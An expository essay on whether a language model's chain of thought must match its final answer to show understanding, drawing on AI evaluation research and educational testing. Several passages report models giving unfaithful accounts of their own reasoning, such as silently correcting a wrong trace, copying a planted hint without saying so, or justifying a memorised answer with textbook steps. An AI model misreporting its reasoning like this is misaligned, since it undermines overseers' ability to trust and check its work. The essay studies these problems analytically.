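# Whether a model's chain of thought must match its final answer to count as evidence of understanding

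## Traces, answers and what it means for them to match

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text a language model writes before it gives its answer, including intermediate sums, options it tries and drops, and the conclusion it reaches. Evaluators often read the trace as well as grading the answer, and many take a sensible trace as a sign that the model understands the problem. But the trace and the answer can disagree. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a model derives X = −11 in its trace and then puts 10 in the answer box. The correct answer was 10, so a grader that checks only the box gives full marks.

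It is unclear how to interpret such a response. The model gave the right answer, but its working failed to solve the problem, and nobody can see why it then wrote down the right number. Jia and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for its answer makes such cases more common.

### How a model writes a trace and an answer

The practice of asking for a trace goes back to Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few examples with the steps written out before each question, and the model then wrote out its own steps. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest models they tried. They called the trace "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but said nobody yet knew how to fully describe the computation behind an answer. Developers now train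 many models to write a trace without any prompting.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads everything so far and computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one, and the longer text goes back in as input. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as a recursion. If S₀ is the user's question and M is the model, then

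Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means that the new token goes on the end. The text is the only thing that carries information from one round to the next. Their analogy is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to the board each time. That person would jot down partial results for later. They would also do some of the work in their head without recording it, and they might use abbreviations that an onlooker misreads.

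The same loop produces the final answer. The model finishes the trace and keeps writing, and the grader treats the text after the trace as the answer. By then the trace is part of the input, so a trained model will usually repeat the number it has just worked out. But no step in the procedure compares the answer with the trace, so the software can pick a token that contradicts the trace if that token is probable enough.

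The usual grading also does not compare the trace with the answer. Jia and colleagues write a response as y = [z, a], where z is the trace and a is the answer. The standard reward is 1 if a agrees with the answer key and 0 if it does not, regardless of z. In the multiple-choice mismatches they examined, the trace mostly ended with one option and the model then gave the letter of another. In open-ended problems, the model more often derived one result and then boxed a different one with no new derivation.

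A trace can match the final answer even if the model revises its result along the way. If a model tries 3, finds an error and settles on 5, an answer of 5 matches. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave in their responses, counts a contradiction only if the earlier result still stands. In its example, a derivation obtains x = 3, checks it by substitution, and then gives x = 5 as the final answer.

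Evaluators also do not always get the full trace. When Santano (2026) collected transcripts from several models for *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Gemini 3.1 Pro returned only a summary of its reasoning, and GPT-5.4 on its default settings returned no reasoning. An answer that disagrees with a summary might still agree with the full trace.

### Four relations between a trace and an answer

Researchers use words like "consistent" and "faithful" for several different relations, and at least four need to be distinguished: match, support, soundness and dependence. A problem from Wei and colleagues can illustrate all four. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, so it now has 9. The traces below are invented, and each is paired with the final answer 9.

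A *match* only requires the trace to reach the same conclusion as the final answer. The trace "We have to keep track of the apples used and the apples bought. That comes to 9" matches a final answer of 9, even though it doesn't show any calculation.

*Support* requires that a reader who sees the trace with the result removed would arrive at the answer. Without "That comes to 9", the trace above doesn't lead to an answer. A reader who can do the sum will get 9 anyway, which makes support hard to test on correct answers. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) applies the test to wrong ones. Its method generates traces meant to explain a student's error, masks the final answer, and has a model continue from there. If the model reaches the student's wrong number, it very probably got it from the trace. A continuation that reaches the correct answer has repaired the mistake and counts as a failure.

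*Soundness* requires that every step be correct and follow from the problem or from earlier steps. A trace might read, "23 + 6 = 28. One of the 20 apples came back from lunch, so they used 19. 28 − 19 = 9." This trace supports the answer 9, but it is unsound because it contains a wrong sum and a made-up claim that an apple came back, two errors that cancel. Some graders ignore soundness on purpose. *SAIL-RL* (2025), a training method for models that handle images and text, uses a judge model (a language model that grades another model's trace). Under the judge's rules, a trace containing 1 + 1 = 3 followed by the answer 3 counts as consistent.

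*Dependence* requires that the model used the trace to produce the answer, so that changing the content of the trace would change the answer. A model could write the sound trace "23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9" without meeting this requirement. The problem, about a cafeteria's apples, appears in the first figure of one of the best-known papers in the field, so a newer model may have memorised the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, which is to alter a step that should matter and see whether the answer changes. If the result of the first step is changed from 3 to 5, a model that relies on its trace should answer 11. A model that still answers 9 either got the number from somewhere else or noticed the change and corrected for it.

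A model's answer can also depend on its trace when the two don't match. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, a sequence that turns up in counting problems), each from the ones before. The program adds 10 to every number it writes down and subtracts 10 from every number it reads, so its written record is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, but it reports 42. It needs those entries to compute its answer, even though the record and the answer appear to disagree. The example leaves open whether real models do anything like this, but it shows that a mismatch doesn't prove the model ignored its trace.

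Faithfulness, probably the most common term in this literature, means that the trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Dependence is an incomplete test of faithfulness. The Catalan program depends on its record, but anyone who takes the numbers at face value will misunderstand the computation. To establish dependence, researchers have to intervene on the model or its text. Match and support are visible in a finished transcript, so Santano studies consistency instead of faithfulness.

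Published figures sometimes combine these relations. Jia and colleagues call a response inconsistent if its trace points to a different conclusion or fails to justify the answer, which puts match and support together. Santano uses a wider category that also includes traces that contradict themselves and traces too thin to have led to the answer. Nwadike and colleagues use "validity" to mean both correct steps and agreement with the final conclusion, so their measure combines soundness and match. A 10% inconsistency rate under one of these definitions is not comparable with 10% under another.

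### Right and wrong answers, with and without a match

A trace can match its answer or not, and the answer can be right or wrong, so there are four kinds of response. The table uses the apple problem again, where forgetting about lunch gives 23 + 6 = 29.

| | Trace matches the answer | Trace does not match the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer correct** | Trace reaches 9, answer is 9. Tempting conclusion: the model understands the problem. | Trace reaches 29, answer is 9. Tempting conclusion: the model was lucky, or the trace is for show. |
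| **Answer incorrect** | Trace reaches 29, answer is 29. Tempting conclusion: the model does not understand, and the trace shows where it went wrong. | Trace reaches 9, answer is 29. Tempting conclusion: the model understood and slipped at the end. |

All the invented traces from the last section belong in the top left cell: the empty one, the one with cancelling errors, and the sound one that a model might have written to fit an answer it had memorised. An evaluator who checks only the answer and the match cannot tell them apart.

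The X = −11 response belongs in the top right. If a problem has only one correct answer, the trace in every response of this kind reaches a wrong conclusion, so the right answer must have come from something else. A change that nothing in the text explains is a silent correction. It might be due to luck, a memorised answer or computation the model didn't write down, and these have very different implications for what the model understands.

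Treating a wrong answer as a sign of failed reasoning is often too harsh. Wei and colleagues examined 50 traces that accompanied wrong answers from LaMDA 137B, a Google model. They judged 46% of the traces almost correct, with only a minor flaw such as a calculation error or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors of meaning or coherence. An accuracy score marks both groups wrong. It also counts the bottom right cell as failure, even where the trace is sound and the model only miscopied the result.

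### What people mean by understanding

It is harder to say what the trace might be evidence *of*. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, decline to define understanding because they think any definition would give only false precision. Still, most people who argue about whether language models understand things seem to have one of three ideas in mind.

One sense of understanding is reliable performance on new cases. A model understands the apple problem if it keeps getting the answer right when the numbers, wording and story change. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) cites philosophers who think this practical mastery is all there is to understanding, or at least all that is worth caring about. Someone who holds that view can test for understanding without reading any traces.

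Understanding can also mean grasping the reasons for an answer. Queloz and Beckmann contrast a novice driver, who knows to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, with a mechanic, who knows how the radiator cools the engine and how a faulty thermostat blocks the flow of coolant, and can therefore work out which repair will help. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, whom Gupta and Pruthi quote, set a higher standard. He thought most people do not feel they understand a proof when they have checked each step, because they also want to know why the steps come in that order. If this is what understanding means, a trace seems the natural place to look for it, since that is where the model would give its reasons.

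The third idea is an internal model of the subject. Queloz and Beckmann say a system understands a domain if it has a mental model that captures how the parts of the domain relate and lets it predict and compress the data. Some evidence for such models comes from inside networks. Gupta and Pruthi describe a language model trained on the board game Othello, where researchers could read the board position from the model's internal activity. They doubt that such a model is enough for understanding. Their counterexample, taken from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer built out of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. A complete record of which dominoes fall when the input is 641 would leave out the fact that explains the pattern, which is that 641 is prime.

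Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding consists in having an internal model, that it brings dependable performance, and that a good explanation is one of the signs people use to detect it. They say these signs are fallible but work because it is hard, "at least for human agents", to keep explaining and predicting well without the model. That qualification matters here because language models have learned from an enormous number of human explanations, and it may be much easier for them than for a person to write a good one without the understanding that normally goes with it.

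### Performance and competence

All of this relies on the distinction between performance and competence, which cognitive science took from the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without being competent, while one who knows the material but panics performs badly despite being competent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes more generally that neither can be inferred from the other.

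Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply this lesson to language models in only one direction, discounting successes but taking failures at face value. One of their examples is a model that fails a problem when limited to a short trace but solves it when allowed a longer one. Taking successes at face value is just as easy a mistake to make. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on a family of ordering problems. Even strong models did reasonably well up to some level of complexity but fell short of competence across the family, so a better score may only mean that a model succeeds on a wider range of problems.

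Writing a trace, like giving an answer, is a performance. A model might write a bad trace despite having the competence, or reproduce a familiar style of explanation without it.

### The question

The match between trace and answer raises three questions. The first is whether it is necessary, so that a trace stops counting as evidence of understanding once the answer disagrees with it. The response in the bottom right cell, where sound working leads to 9 but the final answer is 29, is an awkward case for anyone who says yes. The second is whether a match is sufficient, and the top left cell is awkward for anyone who thinks it is. The third is how far a match should change an evaluator's opinion if it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

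Bayes' rule gives that last question a definite form:

odds of understanding after a match = odds before × P(match | understands) ÷ P(match | does not understand)

Suppose, for illustration, that models that understand a kind of problem produce a match 98% of the time, and models that don't understand it produce one 90% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that a model understands by 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09, which raises an evaluator's confidence from 50% to 52%. A mismatch multiplies those odds by 0.02 ÷ 0.10, or 0.2, which lowers the evaluator's confidence from 50% to 17%. So a match could be very weak evidence of understanding even when a mismatch is considerable evidence against it. If models without understanding matched only half the time, a match would raise the evaluator's confidence from 50% to 66%.

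The real values depend on what the evaluator means by understanding, the kind of problem, and how the developers trained the model. The same calculation applies to support, soundness and dependence. These are harder to check than a match, but each could shift the odds further if models without understanding seldom pass the test.

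## The case for requiring a match, and for requiring more

At a minimum, an evaluator can require a model's chain of thought to match its final answer. Some people would give a response no credit as evidence of understanding if the working leads to one answer and the model gives another, even when the answer given is right. Others think a match is far too easy to achieve, and also want evidence that the working is correct and that the model used it. Both groups worry that a model can reach a right answer without understanding.

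### The argument from lucky answers

The argument for requiring a match goes roughly like this.

1. A right answer is evidence of understanding only so far as a guess, a recalled answer or a shortcut is unlikely to have produced it.
2. When the trace reaches a different conclusion, the reasoning in the trace did not lead to the answer, so something else did.
3. Nothing in the response shows what that was.
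4. The evaluator therefore can't rule out a guess, a recalled answer or a shortcut, and should give the response no credit as evidence of understanding.

The response that derives X = −11 and then boxes 10 could come from a model that saw the problem in training and remembers the 10 but can't solve the problem. Such a model would probably fail if the numbers were changed. Anyone who wants to credit the response has to point to the part that shows understanding. The trace gets the problem wrong, and the answer alone doesn't show how the model got it.

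The conclusion applies to only one response. The model may still understand the problem and show this on its next attempt. An evaluator who accepts the argument can leave mismatched answers out of the accuracy score without concluding anything else about the model.

The argument also applies only to right answers. If a model reasons soundly to 9 apples but answers 29, there is no right answer that luck could explain, so refusing credit requires another reason.

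### Two-tier tests

Teachers have the same problem with multiple-choice tests, because a right answer doesn't show whether the pupil knew it or guessed. One remedy is the two-tier test, in which the pupil picks an answer and then a reason for it. The science educator David Treagust published the founding work on these tests in 1986. As he explains in *Diagnostic assessment in science as a means to improving teaching*, test writers first list what pupils should know about the topic. They then use interviews, written explanations and earlier research to find the mistakes pupils make, which become the wrong reasons in the second tier. A pupil scores only by choosing both the right answer and the right reason.

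In one question for 14- to 16-year-olds, the pupil marks as true or false the statement that magnesium oxide can line furnace walls because it resists heat. The pupil then chooses one of four reasons: the lattice resembles that of silicon, the covalent bonds between the atoms are strong, the forces between the molecules are weak, or the lattice has strong ionic forces. The correct pair is "true" and the strong ionic forces.

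A pupil who guesses has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the first tier right but only a 1 in 8 chance of getting both right. Suppose half the class understands the chemistry and always answers correctly, while the other half guesses. A pupil who gets the first tier right then has a 67% chance of understanding the chemistry, and a pupil who gets both tiers right has an 89% chance.

The second tier also shows teachers what the other pupils believe. Treagust describes a 19-question test that 915 Year 10 pupils took after lessons on chemical analysis. It revealed 18 misconceptions, each held by at least 10% of the pupils. For example, 29% thought a precipitate disappears in excess reagent because the extra liquid gives it more room to dissolve.

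Some of the better figures on lucky answers come from the Force Concept Inventory, a 30-question multiple-choice test of Newtonian mechanics. David Hestenes and colleagues, who developed the test, call a right answer with wrong reasoning a false positive, and a wrong answer with right reasoning a false negative. *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory* (Yasuda, Mae and colleagues, 2018) reports that the developers found false positives "fairly common" when they interviewed students, and put the chance of a false negative below 10%.

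To measure false positives, Yasuda and colleagues gave the test to 1,145 university students in Japan and added subquestions for four of the 30 questions. Each subquestion covered one idea that the original question required. They counted a false positive when a student got the original question right but missed any of its subquestions. For students with middling scores, false positives on those four questions alone made up about 10% of the total score. The count will include some students who understood the physics and made a mistake on a subquestion, but it leaves out lucky answers to the other 26 questions.

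In one of the four questions, a car pushes a truck at constant speed, and the right answer is that each vehicle pushes equally hard on the other. This follows from Newton's third law and holds even when they are speeding up. But some students said the forces were equal because the speed was constant, which misuses the first law. In one earlier interview study, eight in ten of the correct responses came from this mistake. A student who reasons this way will presumably give the wrong answer when the car is accelerating.

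These students' reasoning agrees with their answers, so an examiner who checked only for a match would pass all of them. That examiner would also pass the pupil who thinks magnesium oxide resists heat because of its strong covalent bonds. The two-tier test catches that pupil because its second tier has its own answer key. Two-tier tests are therefore a precedent for requiring a correct reason as well as a match.

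Students who answer correctly sometimes know less than those who don't. Shoji, Munejiri and Kaga studied another question from the same test that involves air pressure. Many students who got it right were unaware of the force of the atmosphere, while many who got it wrong had learned about air pressure without understanding it. In some Japanese classes, the share of right answers fell after the course.

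### Slips

The custom of giving marks for working supports a more lenient rule about mismatches. A maths teacher who gives marks for method will give most of them to a pupil who solves the problem but miscopies the result, while a strict match requirement would give that pupil none. Most people would side with the teacher, because the working shows that the pupil knew how to solve the problem and only slipped when copying the answer.

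Test designers have also learned to be cautious about interpreting a zero on a two-tier question. In *A Review and Comparison of Diagnostic Instruments to Identify Students’ Misconceptions*, Kaltakci Gurel, Eryılmaz and McDermott (2015) point out that the format can't separate a misconception from a lack of knowledge, or real knowledge from a guess. Later tests therefore ask how confident the pupil is, and the most recent ones ask this separately for the answer and for the reason. A pupil who chooses a wrong answer and the correct reason scores zero on a two-tier test. On the most recent tests, the researcher records a false negative if that pupil is sure of both choices, and a lack of knowledge if the pupil is unsure of either.

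The wording of a question can also cause mismatches. Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues describe a study in which Griffard and Wandersee had six college students think aloud while taking a two-tier test on photosynthesis. The sample was very small, and it was not clear whether the students' mistakes came from misconceptions or from the test's wording.

Language models can slip as well. They pick each token by probability, so they occasionally pick a wrong digit in the last line of an otherwise good trace. Suppose a model correctly works out 10, writes "so X = −11" at the end, and then boxes 10. The argument's second premise is false in this case, because the reasoning did lead to the answer and only the summary was wrong. A reader can often detect such a reporting error by checking whether the earlier steps lead to 10. If they lead to −11 instead, as in the example from Jia and colleagues, the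 argument stands.

The match requirement therefore works better as a default than as a rule. An evaluator can reasonably withhold credit from a mismatched response until the rest of the text explains the mismatch. It's unclear how often the text would explain it. The false-negative rate of under 10% comes from students taking a physics test, and there's no reason to expect the same rate for language models.

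### Valid and faithful traces

Some researchers want much more than a match, because a student can give a right answer with a wrong reason. Nwadike and colleagues apply this concern to claims that a model can reason, and distinguish three ways of getting a right answer.

*Memorization* means reproducing text the model has seen, almost word for word. Their example is a question asking for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", which a person who had never seen the term couldn't work out.

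*Comprehension* here means relying on associations that still hold when the wording changes, without step-by-step deduction. In one example, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include "populated areas" and "the desert". The link between "people" and "populated" is enough to choose the answer. Most people mean much more than this by comprehension, and it would not count as understanding in any of the senses discussed so far, except perhaps reliable performance on easy cases.

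*Reasoning* means searching for a connection through intermediate steps. One example describes a study in which a special education programme helped children aged 3 to 5 do better at school, and concludes that a similar programme would help all children. The test-taker has to consider how each option would affect the argument to find the one that exposes its flaw, which is that the group included many children who had already received some other education.

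They describe the search formally. If x is the problem, the solver produces a series of intermediate results

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

and stops at the first one that passes a test, written H(x, sₖ) = 1. Many procedures have several steps. What makes this one a search is that the choice of the next step, and the decision to stop, depend on what has turned up so far. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can't carry out a search of unlimited length before writing one. But it can write down an intermediate result, read it back and carry on, and that is why Nwadike and colleagues look for reasoning in the trace.

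The same question can test different things in different models. A model that has seen three school word problems may have to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by association. If that exact problem was in the training data, the model may just recite the solution. All of these models could give the right answer and write a trace that matches it, because a memorised solution includes its conclusion.

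Nwadike and colleagues therefore grade claims about reasoning by the evidence behind them. At Level 0 a paper reports only whether answers are right. At Level 1 it also shows the traces but doesn't test them, and they consider this weak evidence because a model can write a justification that had little to do with its answer. At Level 2 somebody checks the steps. If a trace has T steps, and v is 1 for a step that passes the check and 0 for one that fails, there are two ways to score it:

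share of valid steps = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T) ÷ T

whole trace valid = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_T

The second measure is 0 if any step fails. In the apple trace with two cancelling errors, only one of the three steps, the final subtraction, is valid, so the trace scores 0.33 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

A valid trace still doesn't show that the model used it, as Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend altering steps to see whether the answer changes, but only as an addition to Level 2 "whenever feasible". A model that recites a textbook solution from memory could therefore reach Level 2 with a perfect score, even though memorization is the first thing they wanted to rule out. If a claim about reasoning needs both valid steps and an answer that depends on them, the top level should require both.

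Their standard limits what an evaluator can claim, and a model that fails it might still be reasoning. Their example is Stephen Hawking, who could not speak for much of his life. This did not affect his ability to reason, but other people needed his speech device to find out what he was thinking.

### "Neither necessary nor sufficient"

Barez, Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They argue that traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, by which they mean the ability to tell how a model reached its output. They object to treating the trace as a way to make a model interpretable, and they estimate that about a quarter of the 1,000 recent chain-of-thought papers they sampled did so.

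Interpretability differs from understanding, since a researcher might know exactly how a model reached its answer and see that it used a crude shortcut. But an evaluator who takes a trace as a sign of understanding usually assumes that the trace shows how the model reached its answer, and Barez and colleagues dispute this assumption.

Barez and colleagues set three conditions for trusting a trace, and call it faithful only if it meets all three. The steps must be correct. They must also affect the answer, so a statement is irrelevant if someone could reverse it and still get the same answer. Finally, the trace must include everything important that influenced the answer. This is an odd use of "faithful", because an accurate account of mistaken reasoning would then be unfaithful. Nwadike and colleagues keep correctness and faithfulness separate, which is clearer.

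A match guarantees none of the three. Barez and colleagues imagine asking a model for the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, with the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" in the prompt. The model may copy 32 into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. The trace and the answer then agree, but the sum is wrong and the trace omits the real source of the number. Barez and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers put an answer into the prompt and checked whether the models acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

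A match can also hide a correction. In another version of the triangle problem, a model wrongly calculates the hypotenuse as 16, then a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. It gets 30, the right perimeter, but anyone who followed the written steps would have got 33. The trace and the answer both give 30, so an evaluator who looks only for a mismatch will find nothing wrong. The objection to lucky answers still applies fully, because the 13 came from somewhere the reader can't see.

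These examples make a good case that a match is not sufficient. The other half of the slogan gets less argument. Barez and colleagues do propose ways to study a model without assuming its trace is accurate, such as swapping or removing parts of its internal activity. They also admit that these methods often need a lot of computing power, can be hard even for experts to interpret, and may not scale to larger models.

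### Whether anyone could meet the standard

Completeness is hard to verify because no number of tests can rule out an influence that the trace omits, though finding one such influence is enough to refute it. Barez and colleagues say they don't mean the condition too strictly. They accept that a trace can be informative without corresponding to every step of the computation, but they don't say how much it may leave out.

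Requiring every step to make a difference can count against a model that understands a problem well. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that explains why √144 = 12. If someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answers 12, because it can reach that answer in several ways. It may remember the fact, calculate it, and recognise similar problems all at once. The trace therefore fails the test, but so would people who know their multiplication tables, and knowing several ways to reach an answer is normally a sign of good understanding. At least on easy problems, the better a model knows the material, the less its answer may depend on what it writes.

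People are also bad at reporting how they think. Barez and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson, who found that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions. They also mention patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. The hemisphere that controls language made up reasons for actions that the other had started. We don't usually conclude from such errors that people understand nothing. Teachers who use two-tier tests also don't check whether a pupil's reason produced the answer. Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues note that a pupil may pick a reason simply because it follows from the answer chosen in the first tier.

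If understanding required a complete and accurate account of one's own thinking, most people would lack it. This is a strong objection to treating faithfulness as part of understanding, but a weaker one to treating it as evidence of understanding. The findings about humans mostly concern why people chose or did something, and they don't show that a person who writes out a proof is usually wrong about how the proof works. A good explanation may also be better evidence of understanding from a person than from a language model, so it can be fair to give a model a test that no teacher would give a pupil.

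Another case that Barez and colleagues discuss shows the problem with dropping the requirement. A model reaches the right diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. The trace matches the answer, every step may be correct, and a doctor may find the explanation useful and be able to check it. But the doctor can learn very little from it about what the model will do with a patient who doesn't resemble the earlier cases.

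### What would count against each view

People who require a match should drop the requirement if right answers with mismatched traces are as good a sign of ability as those with matching traces. To test this, a researcher could collect a model's right answers of both kinds and rewrite each problem with new numbers and a new story. If the model solved the rewritten problems equally often in both groups, the mismatches were probably slips. If it did much worse on problems where the original trace had disagreed with the answer, those answers were probably lucky. The researcher would need to compare problems of similar difficulty, since a model may both slip more and guess more on hard ones.

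The same experiment could test the requirement that the steps be sound. Among right answers with matching traces, if the model did as well on new versions of a problem after a flawed trace as after a sound one, checking the steps would add nothing to an evaluator's estimate of its ability. If models did best on new versions of exactly those problems where altering the trace hadn't changed the answer, that would be evidence against requiring the answer to depend on the trace. The √144 example suggests this could happen on easy problems.

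Barez and colleagues acknowledge that on complex problems the trace may be part of the computation itself, so they say researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. They also name some evidence that would count against their pessimism. If changing the trace on hard problems reliably changed the answer in the expected way, the trace would deserve much more trust there than on a simple sum.

All these tests measure understanding by success on new problems. Someone who thinks understanding means grasping the reasons for an answer doesn't have to accept the result. A student who always gets the car and truck question right, for a reason that happens to work in every case on the test, still doesn't know Newton's third law.

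## The case for judging understanding without the trace

An evaluator could skip the trace and judge a model only by how well it does on new problems. Some researchers favour this because they doubt that the words in a trace mean what they seem to mean. Others think understanding shows in what a system can do, and treat explaining as a separate skill. On either view, it matters little whether the trace matches the answer.

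### Traces as useful text

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want researchers to stop calling traces "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that models do better when they write a trace first, but deny that this is a reason to read the trace as a record of how the model reached its answer.

The argument starts with how models are trained. The reward usually depends only on the answer, so a right answer makes the whole output more likely in future, whatever the trace contained.

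Traces still sound like thinking because models learn from human writing, including examples of people working through problems, and can imitate phrases like "wait a minute". The Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention to an "aha moment" in the traces of its R1 model. When a person says "aha", something has usually changed in their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the only change for the model is one more token in its input. This slightly overstates the point, because the model had to compute something to pick that token, and the computation could have involved finding a better approach, although the word alone doesn't show that it did.

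They then need to explain how a trace could help without meaning anything to a reader. Their suggestion, which they call speculative, is to treat it as an addition to the prompt. For a task T and some extra text A, training looks for an A such that

P(model solves T, given T + A) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

This doesn't require A to make sense to a person. For example, some of the strings that get models to ignore their safety training look like gibberish.

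The main evidence comes from mazes, where a program can check every line of a trace. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small language models from scratch to find a route through a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct route. The traces came from A\*, a standard search program that always explores next the cell n with the lowest

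f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and h(n) is the distance from there to the goal, ignoring walls. The trace lists each cell when the program adds it to its candidates and again when it has finished with it. For another model, the researchers shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with a search of some other maze. A third model trained on mazes and routes alone.

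All three trained on 500,000 mazes without loops. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes that each one solved.

| Traces in training | Same type of maze | Another type without loops | Caves with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 0.0 |
| Shuffled | 83.3 | 85.0 | 11.7 |

Training on shuffled traces helped at least as much as training on correct ones. The model trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, because it had learned to write out a search of a different maze before giving a route through the one in its prompt. Its traces presumably disagreed with its answers nearly every time, so an evaluator who refused credit for mismatches would fail a model that solved 83% of the mazes.

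This shows that a trace can help a model without describing the model's work, but not that traces usually help this way. These models were tiny, with about 380 million parameters, and had not been trained on ordinary language. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results with a bigger model that had already been trained on general text. But *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which studies grade-school maths, reports a notable loss of performance in models of that kind.

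Results from the model trained on correct traces also weaken the argument somewhat. When the model solved a familiar type of maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues take anything below 100% to show that valid traces aren't a reliable guide to right answers, which is a very strict standard. Their evidence from longer problems is better. In a separate test, 88% of right answers had valid traces when the problems were as long as those in training, but only 52% did on the longest problems.

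Kambhampati and colleagues concede that parts of a trace may be readable as reasoning, but they think this may be accidental and that users should therefore check the answer itself. They also worry that traces mislead people. In one of their studies, people who saw a trace or a summary of it became more likely to accept wrong answers. In another, the DeepSeek-R1 traces that worked best for training other models were the ones people found hardest to follow.

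### Explaining as a separate skill

A single correct answer can't show understanding, since the model may have memorised it, so anyone who sets the trace aside needs to test the model on varied problems. In an early version of their paper, Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model that looks up sums in a giant table isn't competent at addition, because it can't handle a sum that isn't in the table, but that a model with a general method is competent, even if no human adds that way. In the journal version, published in March 2026, they call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to dismiss a model's competence because its methods differ from ours. By their standard, an odd trace doesn't count against the competence of a model that can handle new cases.

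Asking for an explanation can also hide a model's competence. Millière and Rathkopf discuss work by Hu and Frank on whether models can tell that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. The models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities they gave to the two sentences than when the researchers asked them which sentence was better. Answering the question required a judgement about grammar, which people don't need to make to speak grammatically. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes a model that can't answer a test about false beliefs in the required format but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different completions. Conversely, models sometimes define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it.

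People can be skilled at something without being able to describe what they do. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) describes a test of 100 people who typed 72 words a minute on average, with 94% accuracy. When given a blank keyboard and 80 seconds to write in the letters, they placed an average of only 15 correctly. Some philosophers would still credit the typists with knowledge. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues that even a minimal skill requires knowing what to do to begin the action, but accepts that some skilled people can't put this knowledge into words.

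Typing isn't a very good model of understanding, though, because nobody thinks a fast typist must understand keyboards. A closer case comes from Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, who found that practice made people better at controlling simulated systems but no better at answering questions about them. One system was a sugar factory that followed the rule

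Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

where P is the output in thousands of tons and W is the workforce in hundreds. If the last output was 5,000 tons and the player hires 800 workers, the next output is 11,000 tons. On about two-thirds of turns the computer also moved the result up or down by 1,000 tons. Players tried to hold output at a target without knowing the rule, and those who did this better tended to answer fewer questions correctly.

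Berry later helped to find a more ordinary reason for this result, which had looked like strong evidence of skill without explanation. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, point out that good players see less of the system. If the target is 9,000 tons and output has reached it, hiring 900 workers keeps it there apart from the random changes, since 2 × 9 − 9 = 9. A good player therefore keeps meeting the same few situations, while a bad player meets many. In the first of two experiments, 38 students each ran the factory for 60 turns and then answered 12 questions, most of which gave them a situation and asked for the next output. As predicted, the experiments showed that better players had met fewer different situations, and that people who had met more of them answered more questions correctly.

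So the best players may have known one small part of the factory well, rather than having a deep grasp of it that they couldn't express. They might have struggled if the target had moved to 4,000 tons. Their scores at the controls overstated what they knew, and the questions helped to show this.

People often get the causes wrong when they explain their own behavior. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right was almost four times as popular as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

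They also describe a problem-solving experiment that Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The room contained poles, pliers, extension cords and other objects. Maier kept asking for new solutions until people got stuck. Then he walked about the room and casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, the person had typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other. When asked how they got the idea, people gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even after persistent questions. Maier had first given some people a hint he had shown to be useless, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said that this hint had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

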